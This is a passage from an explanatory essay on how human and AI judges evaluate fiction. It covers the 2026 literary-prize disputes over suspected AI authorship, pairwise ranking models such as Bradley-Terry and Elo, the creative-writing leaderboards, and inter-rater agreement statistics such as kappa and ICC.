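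A third possibility is that experts prefer human writing in blind tests partly because the tests aren't blind for them. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that their experts were much better than lay readers at telling AI stories from human ones. Anyone who can tell has in effect seen a label, and labels influence judgements. If so, experts preferred the further-trained models' writing either because it was better or because they could no longer tell it was AI. To find out, researchers could ask each judge to guess the author after choosing a passage, then analyse the pairs where the guess was wrong separately. If experts still preferred the human passages when they thought an AI had written them, their preference would be for the writing itself.

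All three explanations probably account for some of the gap, and how much probably varies with the text. The case for trusting experts is clearest for grammar and continuity errors. On whether feelings should be explained or prose should be ornate, experts' preferences show what one audience likes, which is important to a literary magazine that wants to please that audience.

### Judges under suspicion

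Experts also disagree among themselves, as the dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize showed. The jury praised the language of Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" as "precise yet richly evocative", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Michel thought the same language was nonsense. He quoted the description of a man who "shrugs the way men shrug when feeling places a hand on the neck" and asked which feeling.

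Michel also wrote that he was inclined to believe AI had produced the story, though he admitted that people write incoherent metaphors too. He wrote this on 19 May, a month before the organisers finished investigating the allegations. His complaint about the prose doesn't depend on who wrote it, and he said the real question was how such a story could win.

Razmi Farook, director-general of the Commonwealth Foundation, has described the prize's procedure in several statements. The prize is free to enter, and the judges don't see the writers' names. Readers from across the Commonwealth draw up a longlist, then a panel with an expert from each region chooses the winners together. At least seven people read each winning story. Unlike the judges in Amabile's technique, the panel members confer. Discussion can bring out something that one judge missed, but it also means that the readers' opinions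 are not all independent.

The Foundation explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026) why it had not run entries through AI detectors. The stories were unpublished, so uploading them would raise problems of consent and ownership, and the tools can be wrong. All the shortlisted writers had stated that they had not used AI. The Foundation said the prize would have to operate on "the principle of trust" until a reliable method appeared.

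Others did check the stories with software. According to Scroll.in, a scientist at Pangram, which makes an AI detector, said that three of the five regional winners seemed to be partly or wholly AI-written. *Granta* had put the winning stories on its website, and its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked Claude about Nazir's. Rausing (2026) wrote that Claude had called the story "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but had also pointed to passages that didn't fit the pattern. She left the question open and added that the AI's criticism of these writers might reflect bias.

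The Foundation's review took about a month and cleared the regional winners. Farook (2026) reports in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation examined drafts and talked in detail with all five writers about how they had worked. This gave the review an advantage over Pangram and Claude, which had only the finished text.

A similar case followed at the Caine Prize for African writing. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reported in November that the organisers had reviewed Kundizeza's winning story after allegations of AI use and found "no evidence" of it. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the writers accused in this year's prize disputes were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) argues that detectors are unreliable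 and biased against people whose English is not "standard". If so, a prize that relied on them would put these writers at a disadvantage before anyone judged their work.

These disputes also make it hard to get a fresh opinion of the stories. Anyone who reads "The Serpent in the Grove" now has likely heard the accusation, and the experiments with labels suggest that hearing it is enough to make the story's metaphors look worse. The jury read the story before anyone suspected it. Michel may still be right about the shrug, but a fair test of his view would need good readers who have never heard of the case.

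### Time, fatigue and pay

Even good judges need time to read. Farrell's library volunteers had about 45 minutes to read three stories of 1,300 to 1,800 words, score each one and explain the scores. At that pace, comparing two stories takes half an hour. With one judge per comparison, a benchmark of 5,000 such comparisons would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one person. At $40 an hour, the judging would cost $100,000.

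Members of the public who vote on chatbot responses work much faster. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, argues that visitors to the voting site LMArena often spend only a few seconds on a choice. It says this rewards confident prose and a strong opening, because readers take longer to notice restraint or a plot that stops making sense. Its example is a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair.

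Surge built its own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, around slower reading. Its judges include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons, scoring each response overall and on eight qualities, such as creativity and humour, and giving their reasons. One judge counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of a story and called it "excessive to the point of parody". The prompts range from bedtime stories to emails to a landlord, so the overall ranking covers a lot besides fiction.

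Surge supplies expert human judges, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI developers need them. It recruited the panel from its own platform, partly based on their past scores for writing and for evaluating writing. This may select careful readers, but it may equally select people who share the taste of whoever set the scores. Surge doesn't say what it paid the judges or how long they spent on each comparison, although its argument against quick voting depends on the time they spent. Its criticism of quick voting is still plausible, and Karpinska and colleagues, who had no such commercial interest, had similar worries about crowd workers.

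The way an evaluator pays judges can undo the benefit of choosing them well. At $10 per comparison, a judge who spends half an hour on two stories earns $20 an hour, while one who skims both in five minutes earns $120. Paying by the hour removes the incentive to skim but rewards working slowly. Fatigue affects even conscientious judges. People who try to tell AI text from human text become less accurate after about 30 texts in a row, and Ismayilzada and colleagues' two experts had to score 431 stories on five questions each. If every judge reads in a different random order, as Amabile recommended, the same stories don't always come last.

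Farrell asked his readers to mark the passages that had influenced them and write down their reasons. This makes skimming harder, and the comments can show whether a low score was for a dull plot or a confusing sentence. Having to give reasons may also change the scores, as reflection did in Sathya and colleagues' experiment. Readers who have to justify a preference may end up favoring the story that is easier to defend.

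## Scores, pairwise comparisons and rankings

To rank stories, many evaluators now ask judges only which of two stories is better. They do this instead of averaging marks out of ten because people and LLMs use a ten-point scale so inconsistently.

### Why marks are hard to give

Suppose the magazine's editor marks strictly and would give story A a 6 and story B a 5, while a more generous judge would give them 9 and 8. Both judges prefer A. If the magazine sends A only to the editor and B only to the generous judge, B wins 8 to 6. This can't happen when each judge compares the two stories, because a strict judge is strict with both.

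A single judge's standards can also drift. A story that would have got a 7 in the morning may get a 5 in the afternoon, after the judge has read forty better ones. Reading the stories in random order spreads this error across them but doesn't remove it.

Marks also bunch at the top. EQ-Bench, a group of automated tests for language models, replaced the second version of its creative writing test for this reason. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the third version, quotes the developers' explanation that the LLM judge "could no longer tell apart models around the top ability range". EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* lists numerical scoring on many criteria among the tasks LLMs typically struggle with. A judge who would give two stories a 9 can often still say which is better.

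Both texts in a comparison usually answer the same prompt, as in LitBench. *Evaluating Text Creativity Across Diverse Domains* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used shared instructions to make judgements more consistent. Comparing every pair takes much more reading than scoring each story once, because a hundred stories form 4,950 pairs. Evaluators therefore need a way to rank all the stories after comparing only some of the pairs.

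### From wins to ratings

The psychologist Louis Thurstone described a way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores in "A Law of Comparative Judgment" (1927). He wanted to measure things that have no physical scale, such as how serious people consider different crimes. Applied to stories, his theory says that each reading produces an impression of quality, which varies around a fixed average, and the judge picks whichever story made the better impression that time. If story A is only slightly better than B on average, B will often win by luck, but if A is much better, B will rarely win. The proportion of wins therefore indicates how far apart the two stories are in quality.

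In Thurstone's simplest version, the impressions of every story follow a bell curve of the same width and vary independently:

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

Here *a* and *b* are the average impressions, σ is the spread of a single impression, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The √2 appears because the difference between two impressions varies more than either impression alone.

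Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula in 1952 that is easier to work with. They gave each item a strength and assumed that items win in proportion to their strengths, so a story with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. If the strengths are exp(a) and exp(b), A's chance of winning is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a) gives the usual form:

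P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose the magazine's readers compare A with B ten times and A wins seven. B wins six out of ten against a third story, C. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula can be used to predict the result. When rearranged, it gives the gap between two ratings as the natural logarithm of the odds. A is ln(7/3), or 0.85, above B, and B is ln(6/4), or 0.41, above C. That puts A about 1.25 above C, so A should beat C about 78% of the time. Thurstone's formula also gives 78%.

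The readers now compare A with C ten times, and A wins eight. This fits the prediction, but the test is weak because, if the true figure is 78%, A will win between six and ten times in about 95% of such tests. Three wins would have suggested that a single rating per story can't describe these readers' preferences.

A program can use all thirty results at once by adjusting the ratings until each story's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 15 for A, 9 for B and 6 for C. The fitted chances are 71% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 79% for A over C. None of them exactly matches the observed win rate, because all three depend on only two gaps between ratings.

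These ratings measure how consistently judges prefer one story to another, not how strongly. If one of two otherwise identical copies of "The Ladder" has a typo in the first line, nearly everyone will choose the clean copy, so the formula will place the two far apart. *Salt Register*, which a few readers love and most give up on, could end up close to a forgettable story that it beats half the time. Some evaluators therefore also ask how much better the winner is, but judges may differ in what they mean by "much better", as they do with marks.

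### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo's chess ratings apply nearly the same formula one game at a time. After each game, the player's rating changes as follows:

New rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Elo's scale uses smaller units, so a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With C fixed at 1,000, the thirty comparisons above put B at 1,077 and A at 1,231. If K is 32 and A beats C again, A gains about 7 points. If A loses, it drops about 25 points, because a loss was less likely than a win.

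Elo's method updates ratings after each result, which suits chess players because their skill changes. A finished story doesn't change, so recent votes should count no more than old ones, but with Elo's method the same votes in a different order can produce different ratings. Chatbot Arena fits Bradley-Terry ratings instead, as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. The name Elo is still used, however, even for ratings calculated with the Bradley-Terry model, such as the "Elo score" EQ-Bench publishes for its test of emotional intelligence. AI developers also use the Bradley-Terry formula to train many reward models.

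### Comparative judgement in schools

Some schools and examiners mark essays by pairwise comparison. Teachers see two essays at a time and choose the better one without using a mark scheme. A program then turns their choices into ratings.

The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt developed an adaptive version, described in "The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement" (2012). The first rounds pair winners with winners and losers with losers, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the program pairs essays with similar estimated ratings, because close comparisons provide more information about the gap between two essays. In the Bradley-Terry model, an even comparison provides nearly three times as much information as one that the better essay has a 90% chance of winning. In one of Pollitt's trials, 54 judges compared about 1,000 pieces of writing by children aged nine to eleven. Each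 piece took part in about 16 comparisons, and the reliability was 0.96.

Researchers usually estimate this reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that isn't due to error:

Reliability = (variance of the ratings − average error variance) / variance of the ratings

Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed in 2015 that adaptive pairing inflates this reliability estimate. He used simulations, so he knew the true quality of every script and could calculate the true reliability. Adaptive pairing produced estimates well above it, even when the simulated judges chose at random and the true reliability was zero.

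Adaptive pairing can spread out the ratings of equally good essays as if they differed in quality. If sixteen essays are equally good and judges choose between them by tossing a coin, four essays will win both of their first two Swiss rounds by luck. The program then starts pairing these four with one another. The losers' ratings barely fall, because their opponents also look strong. Random pairing would have matched them with low-rated essays, and losing to those would have shown that their earlier wins were luck.

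Reliability also depends on how many times each text is compared. Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 comparative judgement assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per text, while 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since each comparison covers two stories, a hundred stories need 600 comparisons at 12 per story, or 1,500 at 30 per story. If each comparison takes half an hour, that is 300 or 750 hours of work.

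An essay in 16 comparisons gets up to 16 readings, often by different judges, whereas a school essay usually gets one or two. These extra readings may explain part of pairwise comparison's advantage over ordinary marking. A fair test would compare its results with the average of an equal number of marks, adjusted for each marker's severity.

### Three leaderboards for AI writing

Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, lets visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote for one. Votes on creative writing prompts have their own category. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the site's published ranking code, which can add terms for features of a response to the Bradley-Terry formula. If long responses win more often than their models' ratings predict, a term for length accounts for the difference. This keeps a model from rising in the ranking just by writing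 more, but it could also penalise a model whose stories needed the extra length.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing with 1,525 points, four ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, which means an expected win rate of 50.6%. Two days earlier, Arena had shown a lead of nine points. The category had about 1.5 million votes for 425 models, or roughly 7,100 comparisons per model on average. Even if the opponents' ratings were known exactly, 7,100 comparisons between closely matched models would leave a margin of error of about eight points either way on a model's score. The top two models are therefore close to tied. Even the model in fifteenth place, 43 points behind, should beat the leader 44% of the time.

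EQ-Bench's current test, Creative Writing v3, has 32 prompts, and each model answers every prompt three times. The developers chose prompts that expose models' weaknesses in areas such as humour, romance and keeping track of where people are in a room. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, Claude Sonnet 4 first marks each response using a rubric, which gives the tested model a provisional rating. Claude then compares the model with others of similar rating on nine criteria, and awards the winner one to five plus signs to show the margin. The final ratings are calculated with a version of Glicko, an extension of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Testing a model costs about $10.

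In Lech Mazur's benchmark, models write short stories that each include ten required elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. Until 2026, a panel of LLM judges scored each story from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes that version, in which each model wrote 500 stories and seven judges answered 16 questions about each story. In April 2026, Mazur switched to having LLM judges compare stories with the same required elements and decide which is better and by how much. A Thurstone-style model converts these margins into ratings. The first ranking covered 23 models, and 134 of the 253 possible pairs were compared directly.

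| | Arena creative writing | EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | Mazur's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Visitors' own | 32 fixed prompts | Briefs with ten required elements |
| Judges | Visitors | Claude Sonnet 4 | Several LLMs |
| Ratings | Bradley-Terry | Glicko, weighted by margin | Thurstone-style, from margins |
| Standings from | 22 November 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| First | Claude Fable 5.2: 1,525 | Claude Opus 4.7: 2,216 | GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning): 4.04 |
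| Second | Gemini 4 Argon: 1,521 | GPT-5.5: 2,024 | GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning): 3.63 |
| Third | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon: 1,518 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 1,991 | Claude Opus 4.7: 3.34 |

The EQ-Bench standings come from EVY (2026), a company that sells AI writing software. Both these standings and Mazur's predate the models that now lead Arena.

The leaderboards disagree about some models. GPT-5.2 came fifth of 23 in Mazur's ranking but stands 145th of 425 on Arena, well below a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth on Mazur's and seventh on Arena. The two benchmarks use different judges and different prompts, so the rankings alone can't show which difference accounts for GPT-5.2's weaker result on Arena. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), which studied an older version of Mazur's benchmark,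 reports that the two also differ in how closely they track general ability.

Mazur's results also show how much the choice of formula can matter. The Bradley-Terry ratings, which Mazur published for reference, put Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning, reversing second and third place in the main ranking. Two weaker models, Ernie 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, got the same Bradley-Terry rating, −14.98, far below every other model. The main ranking puts them at −1.33 and −1.42, ahead of five other models. They had probably lost every comparison used in the Bradley-Terry calculation, in which case the formula has no finite answer, because a lower rating always fits the results slightly better. A method that uses margins can distinguish narrow losses from heavy ones.

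Rankings also depend on which stories are compared. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of Mazur's 400 story prompts, and the ranking used only the stories the model completed. That is a reasonable way to measure the quality of its stories, but less suitable for someone who needs a story every time.

There is some evidence that pairwise comparisons can rank by merit. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that, on tasks with right answers, ranking models by comparisons agreed strongly with ranking them by accuracy. This counts against the worry that comparisons mainly reward style. It is weaker support for using them to rank fiction, because a judge who can recognise a correct answer may not recognise a good story.

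### No fixed standard

Comparing stories produces a winner even if all of them are terrible. If a magazine receives ten unpublishable entries, one will still rank first, and an editor who looks only at the ranking might print it.

Adding a story can also change the ratings of the others. Suppose the magazine shifts its ratings so that they average zero, giving A, B and C ratings of 0.74, −0.15 and −0.59. If a new story is rated 2 points below C, the average falls, and shifting it back to zero raises C's rating to 0.06. For this reason, Epoch AI stopped updating its record of Mazur's benchmark after the benchmark switched to comparisons. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities combines many tests and needs scores with a fixed meaning, so Epoch AI kept the old 0–10 results from August 2025.

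Evaluators can restore some stability with anchors, which are texts or models whose ratings they hold fixed. EQ-Bench sets DeepSeek-R1 at 1,500 and the much weaker Ministral 3B at 200. Fixing two ratings also fixes the size of a point, so the usual rule that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning need not apply to EQ-Bench's scores. The magazine could use a story it barely accepted last year as an anchor and reject anything that usually loses to it. This standard would still depend on someone's judgment that last year's story was good enough.

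When a judge must choose between two bad stories, the result doesn't show that the judge thought both were bad. Arena's voting page has offered a "both are bad" option, but counting that vote as a tie gives two bad stories the same result as two equally good ones. In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Arena doesn't count skipped votes, so every counted vote from these chats favours one response, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

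A student can't learn what to fix from a record of wins and losses, any more than from a bare total. EQ-Bench's judge chooses a winner on each of nine criteria, one of which penalises "flowery verbosity". An evaluator could fit a separate rating for each criterion, although the halo effect could make the ratings very similar.

### Circular preferences

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank the thriller *Night Ferry*, the prose poem *Salt Register* and the courtroom story *Questions for the Witness*. The first judge ranks them in that order. The second puts *Salt Register* first, *Questions for the Witness* second and *Night Ferry* last. The third puts *Questions for the Witness* first, *Night Ferry* second and *Salt Register* last. Two of the three judges then prefer *Night Ferry* to *Salt Register*, two prefer *Salt Register*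 to *Questions for the Witness*, and two prefer *Questions for the Witness* to *Night Ferry*, so majority votes on each pair don't produce an overall ranking.

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | *Salt Register* | *Questions for the Witness* | *Night Ferry* |
| Lay reader | *Night Ferry* | *Salt Register* | *Questions for the Witness* |
| Crime novelist | *Questions for the Witness* | *Night Ferry* | *Salt Register* |

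*Salt Register* beats *Questions for the Witness*, *Questions for the Witness* beats *Night Ferry*, and *Night Ferry* beats *Salt Register*, each by two votes to one. The Bradley-Terry formula gives all three the same rating and so predicts an even split in each contest. More votes from judges with these tastes won't help, because no single order fits the results. An evaluator can look for such cycles by comparing predicted results with observed ones, as with A and C above, and can fit separate ratings for different groups of readers.

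### Which story comes first

The order of the two texts can influence the choice. When Arena added votes from ordinary chats, its staff found a bias towards the response on the left. They also found an advantage for models made by the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. They added a term to the formula for each. With a term *h* for the left-hand position, the formula becomes:

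P(left-hand text wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + h)))

Here *a* is the left-hand text's rating. If *h* is 0.2, the left-hand text wins 55% of the time against an equally good one. The fitting program estimates *h* and the ratings together from the votes. Mazur's benchmark corrects its margins for a similar bias, and EQ-Bench has its judge compare each pair in both orders.

These corrections work over many votes. If a jury compares its two finalists only once, it can't tell whether the winner was better or was just read first, so it should have some members read the stories in the opposite order.

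## Measuring agreement and interpreting disagreement

Suppose two of the magazine's readers each vote yes or no on printing the same 100 submissions. They both vote yes on 20 stories and no on 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each reader voting yes on 10 that the other rejects.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 20 | 10 |
| First reader: no | 10 | 60 |

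Percentage agreement, the simplest measure, is 80%. But two people who reject most stories will often agree by luck. Each reader said yes to 30% of the stories. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would have said yes to 9% of the stories (0.3 × 0.3) and no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

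κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

The same percentage agreement can go with a much lower kappa. If the two readers agree on printing 2 stories and rejecting 78, and each wants to print 10 that the other rejects, they still agree on 80%. Chance alone would now give 79%, so kappa falls to 0.05. Although the readers agree on 78 rejections, they agree on only 2 of the 22 stories that at least one of them wants to print.

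Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction to three or more judges, using the average agreement over all pairs of judges. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha allows for judges who skipped some stories, and it can treat a 7 against an 8 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9. When every judge answers every question and there are only two options, alpha and Fleiss' kappa give nearly the same result. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. Kappa averaged 0.068 and alpha averaged 0.070.

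For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the stories:

ICC = variance between stories / (variance between stories + variance due to judges)

Some versions of the intraclass correlation count differences in judges' strictness as error, while others ignore them if the judges rank the stories alike. The figure can also describe the reliability of either a single judge's scores or the average of several judges' scores.

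All these corrected statistics depend on the stories as well as the judges. If the variance between stories is 4 and the variance due to judges is 2, the ICC is 0.67. If the same judges read stories much closer in quality, with a variance of 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.11, even if they read just as carefully. The seven students used the Psychological Depth Scale, which covers five qualities, including empathy and authenticity. Earlier readers had reached an alpha of about 0.72 with this scale on stories that differed widely in quality. The stories in each of the students' pairs were much closer in quality, and the students had to pick a winner even if they had no preference. On average, two students made the same choice 53.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

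*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports a similar pattern for readers who compared human and machine translations. Two readers agreed on 63.7% of passages, but on 79.5% of those where both saw a clear difference. High agreement on an ordinary set of submissions therefore doesn't show that a jury will agree about its finalists.

### Reliable averages from unreliable judges

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) studied how people grade without a common standard. They had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five.

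With 53 readers per paper, a few eccentrics are enough to fill both ends of the scale, so those figures exaggerate the disagreement. The median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better guide. It is still low, but the average of many such readers can be very reliable, as the Spearman-Brown formula shows:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one judge, estimated by the correlation between two judges, *k* is the number of judges, and *R* is the reliability of their average. When *r* is 0.31, *R* is 0.69 for five readers, 0.82 for ten and 0.96 for all 53. Another 53 readers from the same fields would probably produce nearly the same average grades, although any two of them would disagree as much as before.

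The Spearman-Brown formula also helps in interpreting HANNA, a dataset of 1,056 stories from *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022). Each of its 96 prompts has one human story and one from each of ten automatic systems. Three crowd workers scored every story from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The published ICCs describe the average of the three workers' scores, which is more reliable than a single worker's scores. The last two columns below apply the formula to the published figures.

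| Criterion | ICC, average of three workers | 95% interval | One worker | Workers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16–0.37 | 0.11 | 31 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10–0.48 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25–0.41 | 0.15 | 24 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34–0.55 | 0.22 | 15 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.48 | 0.18–0.65 | 0.24 | 13 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.30 | 10 |

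Three workers supplied more than 78% of the ratings, so the ratings came from a less varied group than one would expect from these numbers. Agreement might have been higher or lower with a different three.

Liu and colleagues had three annotators look for the stages of a plot in 200 very short stories, then compared their ICCs with HANNA's. Their ICCs were 0.64 for the number of stages, 0.67 for whether the events connect, 0.58 for whether a retelling keeps the original's key stages, and 0.36 for logic. Both studies used the same version of the ICC with three raters, so the values are mathematically comparable. But finding a disruption in a few sentences is easier than judging how engaging a longer story is. Even on these very short stories, agreement about logic was below HANNA's average of 0.40.

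Other published figures are harder to compare. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.70 for surprise, far above HANNA's 0.28. But it measured surprise in comments on a debating forum, used four raters instead of three, and used a version of the ICC that ignores differences in how strict the raters are.

### Carelessness, unclear criteria and taste

In one HANNA prompt, a former exterminator is in an afterlife where people must fight every creature they ever killed. A human writer responded with a story about someone who has been fighting for 3,000 years, with raccoons scratching at his eyes every morning. The three workers gave it 5, 2 and 4 for relevance, and the 2 is hard to explain except by careless reading. For complexity they gave 1, 3 and 4, perhaps because "how elaborate the story is" could refer to the plot or the prose. For engagement they gave 4,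 2 and 4, which may just mean that one of them didn't enjoy it.

An evaluator should respond differently to each cause of disagreement: discard careless ratings, rewrite unclear criteria, and keep differences of taste as information about readers. A single judgment from each reader can't show which cause explains a disagreement. Spangher and colleagues split preferences into parts that criteria can and can't capture, but their formula combines noise and personal preference in one leftover term.

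Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to check for. Chhun and colleagues rejected ratings that took under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character mentioned, but a worker can pass both checks without finishing the story. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied how people read two responses before choosing one, found that readers tended to skip the later parts, and someone who does this with a story misses the ending.

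The seven students' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Each pair had about 1,000 words, so the fastest student must have read at about 550 words a minute, more than twice an ordinary reading speed, even if answering the six questions took no time. That student may not have read every story properly. But leaving out any one student changed the overall result by only two to four percentage points, so one careless reader can't explain it.

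A stronger check is to have judges rate the same texts again months later, when they have forgotten their first answers. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's ratings of images correlated at 0.79 with their own ratings from five months earlier, and at about 0.67 with other people's. So some, but not all, of the apparent disagreement between people arose because each person rated inconsistently.

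A judge can be inconsistent without being careless. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The divisions stayed fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels had kappas of only 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had designed the labelling scheme. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same function one step earlier or later, which looks more like a second reasonable interpretation than a lapse of attention. The study had only one reader and didn't involve judging quality, but its results are a reason to look at how a judge's answers changed before discarding them.

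To find unclear criteria, evaluators can hold a calibration session. Judges score a few stories, explain their scores to one another, agree on what each criterion means, and then score new stories alone. If they now agree much more, the criteria were probably unclear. But judges may also agree more because they have adopted one another's taste, a risk that also applies to the training for WritingPreferenceBench. Clearer wording won't resolve a disagreement between readers who notice the same things in a story but value them differently.

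*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a more formal version of this check. Four annotators judged how one sentence related to another and wrote their reasons, then reviewed their own reasons and everyone else's. After the annotators rejected their own mistakes, each item had an average of 1.50 different answers left. The average was 1.28 when the other annotators' reviews were used to filter the answers instead. Many items therefore still had more than one defensible answer.

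Rising agreement can also be misleading. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated 250 texts on which their first ratings had shown little agreement. Their new ratings correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones. The annotators may have come to understand the scale in the same way, but some of the 250 texts were ones on which annotators had originally differed by more than 50 points, and such extreme gaps tend to shrink anyway when texts are rated again.

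Without repeat ratings, it is hard to tell whether low agreement reflects differences in taste or careless reading. A version of *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* with 516 general readers reports a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 among readers with postgraduate training in writing and 0.08 among the general readers. The researchers had expected general readers to agree less because their tastes vary. Careless reading would also produce a low kappa, but it can't fully explain this one, because the general readers clearly preferred the AI prose overall, and random choices would have produced no overall preference.

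### Groups of readers and individual taste

If readers disagree because of taste, the same groups of readers should agree with one another across many stories. Diederich and colleagues looked for such groups with factor analysis, which identified readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. More than half of the variability in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. In the rest, they found a substantial core of agreement and five "schools of thought", which they associated with ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Profession did not predict taste well, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

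Diederich later used these factors to build a marking scale, and critics objected that he had reduced writing to a formula. Haswell had been one of those critics, but in *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014) he defended Diederich after reading a collection of Diederich's mostly unpublished papers. Haswell argued that Diederich had meant the scale as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences. Calibration sessions have a similar purpose.

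Groups of judges who agree can also appear by chance. If judges scored stories by tossing coins, some would still give similar scores, and a program that groups judges by agreement would put them together. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, found three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays but warned that the groups might be accidental.

The ARGUS study had seven students decide which forum comments contained a story. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 overall, but 0.50 and 0.61 within two groups of students who agreed with one another. Some of that rise would have occurred whatever caused the disagreement, because the students were grouped by how much they agreed. Nabhani and colleagues also divided the comments randomly into two halves and found that the order of the students from strictest to most lenient was the same in both. This shows that some students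 had a broader idea of a story than others, but not that there were two distinct groups. A better test would form the groups using half of the comments and measure agreement on the other half.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno compared 101 readers across five datasets containing 1,471 stories in total. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and variation in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a separate model to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, based on the differences in these features. They then recorded how heavily each model relied on each feature. In effect, this gives each reader their own weighted sum of features for judging quality, although the models also allowed features to interact.

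A program sorted the readers into two groups by these weights, without any information about who was an expert. Most of the lay readers fell into one group and most of the critics and professional writers into the other, while literature students were in both. Predictions for the first group relied more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while those for the second relied more on variety of topics, rhythm and emotional tone.

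But the critics and the lay readers had read different stories. The critics compared AI stories with work by accomplished authors, while one set of lay readers rated film synopses by ordinary writers and a small language model. If every story a reader sees has similar rhythm, rhythm can't help predict that reader's preferences, however much they care about it. The two profiles may therefore partly reflect the choice of stories, not just the readers' tastes. Testing this would require both kinds of reader to rate the same stories.

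Some researchers now try to predict or imitate a particular reader's response to a new story. *PREFINE* (2025) summarises a user's past story evaluations, then has an LLM play that user and suggest how to revise a new plot. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead assigns a judge a role, such as the fiction editor of a literary magazine who dislikes melodrama and gives no credit for length. A role is easier to set up, but real editors don't all share the tastes it describes.

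Predicting one reader's choices is a different aim from that of Chen and colleagues, whose model predicted total votes on a forum. Their model picked the more popular story in about 74% of pairs, but the winner in each pair had at least 50 upvotes and the loser had none, so the pairs left out most close calls. A personal model should have to beat a popularity model like this one, because if a reader mostly likes what everyone likes, a program can predict their choices well without knowing anything about them.

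### When half the readers love a story

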